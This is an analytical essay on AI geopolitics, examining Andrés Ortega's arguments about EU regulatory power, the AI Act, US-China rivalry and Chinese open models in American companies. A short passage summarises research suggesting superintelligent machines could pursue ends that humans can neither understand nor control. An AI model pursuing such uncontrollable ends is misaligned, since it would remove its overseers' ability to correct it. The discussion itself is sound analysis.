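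The EU also had regulatory power: it could make companies and governments abroad follow its rules. Ortega's main evidence was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people control over their personal data. Some countries and US states, including California, were adopting its approach, and American companies complied to keep operating in Europe. The GDPR had less force against China, where the government can demand data from any company operating there, including European data.

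Even so, Ortega argued that the EU could not become a regulatory superpower without first becoming a real digital power. In the essay on Spain he quoted the economist Guntram Wolff's line that "referees don't win". He illustrated the point with the pandemic, when Apple and Google, which together had over 90% of the market for phone operating systems, designed their own contact-tracing system and the Commission responded with guidance. By 2024 he had a stronger example in Washington's restrictions on ASML's exports to China, which subjected one of Europe's few technological leaders to American rules.

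Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues that the EU already has the power Ortega said it couldn't have. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she accepts that the EU has many weaknesses but calls it the only global regulatory superpower. According to Łabuz's summary of the theory in *The 'reverse Brussels effect'*, international companies adapt to the EU's strict rules, even outside Europe, because its market is so large and rich. On this theory, the EU can influence Google without having a Google of its own, as long as Google wants European customers.

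Ortega had made a similar point in January 2018. In Real Instituto Elcano's *The EU’s global normative influence*, he traced the EU's influence to its internal market, its courts and its power to fine companies. He thought then that internal division limited this influence. Ireland, for example, had declined to collect the €13 billion in back taxes that the Commission had ordered Apple to pay it.

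The GDPR supports Bradford's argument because it spread even though Europe had no large platforms. Ortega's condition therefore can't be necessary for every kind of rule. Otero-Iglesias and Rodríguez also say the Brussels effect was real and powerful for years, particularly in data protection. It is still unclear whether AI works the same way.

### The AI Act as a test

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI and severely restricts some, such as face recognition. Hafied predicted in February 2025 that the Act might have much less effect abroad than the GDPR, because companies can use different algorithms for the European market. The Brussels effect depends on one worldwide product being cheaper than two. A company that has reorganised its customer records to satisfy the GDPR has good reason to keep them that way everywhere, but an AI developer can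 switch off a feature in Europe or launch it there later.

Events since then support both sides. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice on how to meet them, while Meta refused. The signatories presumably wanted to avoid trouble in a valuable market, as Bradford would expect.

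In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. They would instead apply by December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and by August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Another was concern about European competitiveness, which fits Ortega's argument better than Bradford's, since the European market hadn't shrunk. A government that thinks its own companies are falling behind will hesitate to impose strict rules on them, even if its market is large enough to attract foreign companies.

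Access to the market seems to be enough to make most large companies cooperate inside Europe, but the AI Act seems unlikely to become a world standard while the EU is delaying some of its main provisions. Łabuz also warns that critics now use the EU's rule-making to demonise the EU and attack liberal values.

### Shared principles, different code

Ortega examined an earlier stage of this contest in *Geopolítica de la ética en Inteligencia Artificial*, a working paper that Real Instituto Elcano published in January 2020. By early 2019, governments, companies and professional bodies had produced almost 90 sets of ethical principles for AI. Most included the principles that AI should serve people, respect their autonomy, avoid harm, treat them fairly and be explainable.

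The great powers also agreed on AI principles, at least formally. Forty-two countries, including the US, signed the OECD's principles in May 2019. The next month the G20 endorsed principles that drew on them, with the support of China and Russia. An academy with government backing drew up Beijing's 15 principles, which call for sufficient respect for privacy, dignity, freedom and human rights. The Trump administration's "American values" included respect for intellectual property and everyone's chance to pursue their dreams.

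Ortega thought the real differences would appear when people tried to build the principles into algorithms. He cited Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who argued that words such as "fairness" and "privacy" conceal unresolved political disagreements. Governments can endorse fairness without agreeing on what it means, but engineers have to choose a definition to build it into a system.

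The IEEE, an international engineers' association, proposed that developers identify the norms of the community that will use a system, build those norms into it, and check that its behaviour conforms to them. If developers followed this procedure faithfully, they would produce different systems in different countries.

Ortega's clearest example of how the three powers differ is face recognition. He cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who calls China's approach "techno-utilitarian" because it puts the greatest good of the greatest number above individual rights. Lee thinks this helps explain why Chinese consumers worry less about cameras that detect inattentive pupils in classrooms. The EU's guidelines, by contrast, require protection of personal data throughout an AI system's life. In Ortega's summary, the American approach focuses more on risk, the European on privacy and precaution, and the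 Chinese on state surveillance.

The argument is convincing, but Ortega's evidence is about how governments and companies use AI, and he gives no case of two countries programming the same principle differently. He also saw that the divisions aren't only between countries. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 86% of executives in several countries said they had seen ethically questionable uses of AI in their own companies in the previous two or three years.

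The paper has little on the gravest risks. Ortega deliberately left military uses for another occasion, though he conceded that they bear directly on AI ethics. His only observation about them was that swarms of robots with no central control would make it hard to assign responsibility for their actions.

Ortega cited research by Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrián and others on superintelligence, AI that surpasses the most brilliant human minds. They concluded that simple rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics might not be enough, because such machines could pursue ends that humans could neither understand nor control. Ortega asked who would write better rules. He also described a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for a machine whose only goal is to realise human values, but which is unsure at first what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. He didn't discuss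 whether a race between states would make such machines harder to control.

### Selective decoupling and compatible rules

In 2020 Ortega wanted Europe to cut some technological ties with China, but far fewer than Washington wanted. He considered such selective decoupling inevitable. Spain was already doing this in 5G networks, where it followed Britain in keeping Huawei's equipment out of core functions but allowing it elsewhere. The EU had also agreed on a system for screening foreign investment in strategic companies, though member states kept the final decision.

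The 5G case also shows that selective decoupling can reduce competition and raise prices. By Ortega's account, the number of main suppliers had fallen from 15 to three in a decade. Excluding Huawei would leave only Ericsson and Nokia, both of which charged more. Europe would struggle to protect its own manufacturers and have more competition at the same time.

Ortega proposed that the EU and the US keep their own AI laws but agree on enough common principles for companies to operate under both. He warned that if they failed to agree, China and others would fill the gap.

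Ortega's model for compatible rules was the Privacy Shield, an arrangement that let more than 5,000 companies transfer personal data from the EU to the US. On 16 July 2020, eight days after the Spanish paper came out, the EU's Court of Justice struck it down because American surveillance law didn't protect Europeans' data well enough. The replacement, which took three years to put into force, shows that compatible rules are possible, but the EU and the US have to agree on more than Ortega suggested, including what intelligence agencies may do.

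### From a Spanish hub to seven gigafactories

In their 2019 plan, Arteaga and Ortega tried to turn "aim at the next wave" into policy for Spain. They thought the country had good algorithms, some competitive research centres and good telecoms networks, but lacked large datasets, cloud services and computing capacity. Its researchers were badly paid and on insecure contracts, so many left. Arteaga and Ortega didn't trust the existing estimates of Spain's strength in AI, which mixed real capabilities with fictitious ones, and asked for a proper map and an annual index.

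Their main proposal was a research hub modelled on the Vector Institute in Toronto. Companies would pay for the first group of top researchers, who could keep their university posts, and public money would follow. Spain would build an "ecosystem" of ministries, regional governments, companies and universities around the hub, with political leadership from the prime minister's office. It would apply AI to public services and to industries where it had an advantage, rather than try to build a general platform.

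Concentrating on a few uses made sense for a medium-sized country, but the proposed budget was tiny. Arteaga and Ortega asked for public and private spending to reach about €200 million a year within three to five years. That is 1% of the Commission's €20 billion target for the EU, though Spain had roughly 8% of the EU's economy.

Europe's current plans are much larger and put computing power first. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a meeting in Dublin that Europe would build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). She put the total cost of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more. Later that month, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030, EUbusiness reported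 in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (November 2026). The envoy also wants to concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics, much as Arteaga and Ortega did.

The gigafactories address a shortage that the 2019 plan identified but gave little money to fix. Each would cost a little over €4 billion, while the American Stargate project, which OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, had a planned budget of $500 billion.

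The 15% target looks very hard to reach. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that all countries outside the US and China together have only about 18% of the world's AI computing power. Europe alone would have to reach nearly that share while American companies keep adding capacity. The EU looks set to miss its similar target for chips. Even if the gigafactories open on time, they will probably run on Nvidia's chips, so Europe would depend less on American cloud companies but just as much on American chip designers.

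## Whether the race changes the balance of power

Ortega cared about chips, data and rules because he thought they would decide which countries have power over others. He never set out the whole argument in one place, but across his 2018 and 2020 texts it has four steps:

1. A country needs technological superiority to be an economic and military power.
2. AI is central to technological superiority.
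3. The country that leads in AI therefore gains power over the others.
4. The leader also sets the norms that smaller countries follow.

The Trump administration reasons similarly. In its AI action plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", it called for removing barriers to innovation. Trump had already rescinded Biden's safety-reporting requirements for AI companies, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. If they are right that the race isn't worth running, the US has given up some safety for very little benefit.

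### From technology to power

In July 2020 Ortega called technological superiority an essential prerequisite of power, including military power, but this is too strong. By his own account, Russia was still an existential threat to the US because of its nuclear weapons, though Washington no longer saw it as a superpower. Even if technological superiority were a prerequisite, it wouldn't guarantee power. Japan led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s without becoming a military power, so the leader in AI won't necessarily dominate anyone. Ortega's argument would be stronger if he treated technology as one source of power among several.

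The claim that AI is central is easier to support. Ortega called AI a "horizontal" technology because it contributes to advances in many other fields, and current models can write software and break into it.

Ortega's evidence about norms was that 64 states used Chinese AI surveillance systems, often developed with help from Western companies. A government that buys such a system adopts Chinese technical standards and may find them expensive to replace. But it can use the cameras for its own purposes, so the figure is better evidence of China's market share than of its political influence.

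### Cold War or interdependent rivalry

The title of the February 2018 column described a "global Cold War" over AI. Ortega took the idea from Eurasia Group, a consultancy that had put a "global tech Cold War" among the year's ten greatest risks. But he also thought everyone might win, some more than others.

This is plausible for wealth but not for power, which is relative. If AI makes the US 10% richer and China 20% richer, both gain, but the balance of power moves towards China. Ortega's optimism therefore doesn't remove the reason for the rivalry.

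In *The US versus China*, a column of 3 September 2019, he compared the names then in use:

- "Great-power competition" fits China's aim of overtaking the US by 2049, the centenary of its communist revolution. But Ortega cited the analyst Michael Mazarr, who objected that military force wasn't central to this contest, as it had been to earlier ones.
- A "new Cold War" would need something like the old one's military balance, proxy wars, rival blocs and competing economic systems. Ortega saw no real equivalent between the US and China, at least not yet.
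- "Decoupling" would produce two technological ecosystems. Ortega feared that other regions, not only Europe, would have to choose between them, and wondered whether a digital non-aligned movement might follow.
- A "trade and technology war" describes the tariffs and export bans. He thought these might come too late to stop China and would make it self-sufficient sooner.

Ortega tentatively suggested the term "interdependent rivalry" for a contest between powers that still need each other's markets and technology. He admitted at the end that nobody yet knew what to call the situation.

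The July 2020 paper applies the same idea to American strategy. Ortega wrote that Washington wanted competition with interdependence, not a new Cold War. But he also wrote that it wanted to slow China by separating from its technology as far as possible, which is incompatible with interdependence. His account was more consistent when he added that the US wanted, at a minimum, to renegotiate the terms. On this reading, Washington wanted China to keep needing American technology while the US needed less from China.

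He also rejected a return to CoCom, the Cold War system through which Western countries withheld military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. He thought China was far too integrated into the world economy and that Europe would resist.

### Chinese models in American companies

In 2020 interdependence mostly meant that China bought American chips and Western companies bought Chinese goods. By 2026 American companies were also using Chinese AI. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, examines three of these companies.

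Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an outside developer recognised it.

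China also needs American companies. The chairmen accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and report that American firms help supply Chinese laboratories with training data. The rivalry is as real as this dependence. In July 2026 a tender for a Chinese military cyber-training facility required the use of DeepSeek, and the committees found that some of the model families the Chinese military wanted were also present at major American companies.

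The chairmen fear a repeat of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Their own evidence suggests that companies depend less on Chinese models than the networks did on that equipment. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid the Chinese developers. A company can also keep running a model it has downloaded, whatever the developer does next, whereas a Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia can't copy the chips it already has.

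The chairmen's argument is stronger for future versions of the models. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Companies that have built products around Qwen or Kimi would then have to pay for newer versions, switch to other models, or fall behind by keeping the old ones.

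Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the proposed remedies, which include an American programme for open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That would be the kind of selective decoupling Ortega expected from Europe. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the state-run Global Times quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about costs, since the companies chose these models largely for their low price.

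### TikTok and ideology

Ortega's column *The TikTok war*, from 21 July 2020, describes how a third country, India, hurt China, one of the leaders in the race. India had just banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, soon after an armed clash on the two countries' Himalayan border. The official reason was that the apps could pass users' data to the Chinese government, but Ortega noted that nobody had produced evidence that TikTok did so. *The geopolitics of 'platforms'*, an academic article on the parallel dispute in the US, describes TikTok's data practices as similar to those of its American competitors.

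India brought in less than 1% of the revenue of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but it had the most TikTok downloads of any country, about 200 million. Six of India's ten most downloaded apps in 2019 were Chinese. Ortega thought India's ban on Chinese apps mattered for AI because apps are a major source of training data, including for face recognition, and play a large part in setting technical standards. If other countries copied India, they could undermine the "digital Silk Road", Beijing's project to spread its technology abroad.

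This counts against the claim that other countries follow the leader's norms. India imposed its own rules on Chinese companies while helping Indian app makers. But few countries have a large enough market to do this, so the claim may still hold for the rest.

In *The US versus China*, Ortega saw no ideological contest comparable to the Cold War's. By 13 October 2020, in *Ideology also plays a role in relations with China*, he thought ideology was becoming steadily more important, though it still worked differently than during the Cold War. The Soviet Union had offered a rival economic model and could rely on some Western communist parties, while China was building influence through trade, investment and infrastructure.

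Ortega thought other countries couldn't copy the whole Chinese system, because it depends on a disciplined party, a strong work ethic and a meritocratic tradition. But they could copy what he called "techno-authoritarianism", the use of new technology, psychology and neuroscience to organise an authoritarian state. This helps explain how Chinese surveillance systems could spread to 64 states without their governments adopting China's political system.

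Ortega thought ideology was also useful to China's rivals, because the repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong gave them a way to slow Chinese technology and shared values might hold together a coalition against Beijing. He acknowledged that Europe's own record wasn't clean, noting that Amnesty International had accused three European companies of exporting surveillance technology to China. He also cited Elbridge Colby and Robert Kaplan, who warned that ideology could lead the US into strategic errors, as it had in Vietnam.

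### Does the US need Europe?

Ortega's July 2020 paper starts from the premise that the US, despite its large companies and global power, is too small to meet future challenges alone, and that it and its partners, mainly in Europe, need each other. He argues this partly on practical grounds, quoting James Lewis of CSIS, who considered allies essential for export controls, financial restrictions and counterintelligence. An American export ban achieves little if China can buy the same thing elsewhere.

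Ortega therefore proposed a transatlantic agenda on China, with more shared intelligence about Chinese investments and close cooperation with Japan and Australia. Trump was making this harder by imposing tariffs on the EU and calling it "worse than China". Ortega's view of Europe was not entirely consistent, because a partner the US can't do without should be able to act, yet that October he described Europe as "more of a stage than an actor".

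The argument is much stronger for chips than for models. American companies train models without much European help, but their chip supply depends on Dutch lithography machines, and the US government can't keep those machines out of China unless the Dutch government cooperates.

Transatlantic relations in 2025 and 2026 were worse than Ortega had hoped, but Washington still got some of the cooperation he wanted. Trump put new tariffs on European goods and pressed Denmark to give up Greenland. Yet in a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to align its technology-security requirements with Washington's to prevent leaks to "destinations of concern". The Senate bill to make the Netherlands and Japan match American export limits also relies on pressure. The US evidently needs its allies' cooperation, but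 can sometimes get it without the shared agenda that Ortega thought necessary.

Pressure may work less well over time. CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, attributes Spain's recent turn towards China mainly to trade, but also to the wish for a counterweight to an "increasingly unpredictable US". Ortega had already written, in an analysis that Iberchina quotes, that Spain didn't want to be caught in a decoupling between the two powers and was looking for a European "special path". In *Why Spain Chooses Engagement With China*, Otero-Iglesias and Esteban write that whether the rest of Europe follows depends as much on China's policies as on Madrid's ability to persuade.

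Some American strategists have also lost interest in the kind of alliance Ortega had in mind. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* recommends replacing traditional political and military alliances with economic networks of states, companies and sovereign wealth funds, which would help pay for infrastructure. Under such a plan, a Gulf state with money to invest could matter more to Washington than most European allies. The House chairmen still recommend working with allies, so even Republicans haven't settled the question.

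### When companies and governments disagree

In February 2018 Ortega wrote that states might take one side in the race and corporations another. His example was Google, which had announced plans to open AI research centres in China and France.

At first Google fitted the description well. In June 2018, after employees protested, it decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The following year America's top general told Congress that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. But the company later moved closer to the US government again, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

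The Pentagon later designated Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The dispute had nothing to do with helping China. Ortega was right that companies don't simply follow their governments, but "sides" is misleading if it suggests that they join the other country.

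In *Las otras geopolíticas de la inteligencia artificial*, Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher (2024) borrow a better distinction from Bradford, between the "horizontal" battles governments fight with each other and the "vertical" ones they fight with large technology companies. A company can be its government's ally in the first and its opponent in the second. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, for example, supplied technology to Ukraine's armed forces while regulators were trying to limit the power of the big platforms.

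AI companies can also gain from the idea of a race between states. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT, it became popular in American policy circles to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or outperform people at most tasks, was imminent and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would seize lasting dominance. Companies that want fewer rules or more public support have a reason to encourage this belief, so it is worth checking carefully, even though it may be true.

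### One race or several

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the competition has no single finish line. The US and China compete in advanced models, computing infrastructure, the worldwide spread of their technology and the use of AI in machines, and a lead in one area doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher note, for example, that China held 61% of the world's AI patents, but the US had produced more of the notable models. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, with American companies ahead in advanced services while Chinese ones spread cheaper technology and put AI into factories and infrastructure.

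Kahl's objection weakens the American action plan more than Ortega's argument, because Ortega can accept that nobody wins outright as long as a lead brings some power while it lasts. The July 2020 paper already treats 5G networks, AI and chips, and online services as separate areas of competition. China had leapt ahead in 5G, where no US company could make the necessary equipment, while large American companies dominated online services.

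A lead in AI may not last long. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and predicts that competitors will replicate AGI too. There is already a smaller example in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at hacking. Five months later, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that an open-weight model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits at a comparable level.

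Even so, a five-month lead can be valuable. Anthropic used the time to let selected organisations find and fix flaws in their software with Mythos Preview, as Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). A government could use a similar lead to attack. The nuclear comparison also supports Ortega in one respect, because nuclear weapons were a true revolution in military affairs, as the Lowy Institute points out.

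A race can be dangerous even without a finish line, because governments that believe in a decisive advantage will act as if one exists. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, with only money and physical limits to restrain them.

In *Open models and practical propagation*, from the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, Borràs (2025) raises a different objection, that Beijing cares less about building the most advanced model than about getting AI into use. Its "AI+" plan aims to spread the technology through manufacturing, health care and government, and Chinese companies give away open models that start-ups elsewhere can adapt. Borràs cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that the countries that gained most from the steam engine, electricity and the internet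 were those that spread them best through their economies, rather than their inventors. The effects usually took ten or twenty years to appear.

If Ding is right, having the best model is a poor measure of who leads. But this changes Ortega's third step more than his fourth, because Borràs also expects widespread use to give China influence over standards and values. It is unclear how use turns into influence. Airbnb can adapt Qwen and run it in the US without giving Alibaba any say in what it does. Censorship built into the models is a more direct route, particularly if schools or governments rely on them. China may also promote open models partly out of necessity. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley quotes, thinks Beijing does so because it is more limited at the frontier.

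Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher object to the view of the race as a contest between three powers because it leaves out other countries, such as India and the United Arab Emirates. The UAE appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017 and released open models in Arabic for countries that fear depending on the great powers. The view also leaves out South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, without which neither superpower can get the most advanced chips, as well as the countries that mine the necessary minerals and the people in Kenya, India or Venezuela who label training data for low pay.

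Ortega considered third countries mostly as places that would have to choose between two systems. The best defence of his view is that a country can contribute to AI without having power over it. A country has power if it can withhold something that others can't easily replace. Taiwan has this power because of its factories, but Kenya doesn't, however necessary its data workers are, because companies can move their tasks to another country. The Emirates are somewhere in between, since they have their own money and models but still need American permission to buy the best chips.
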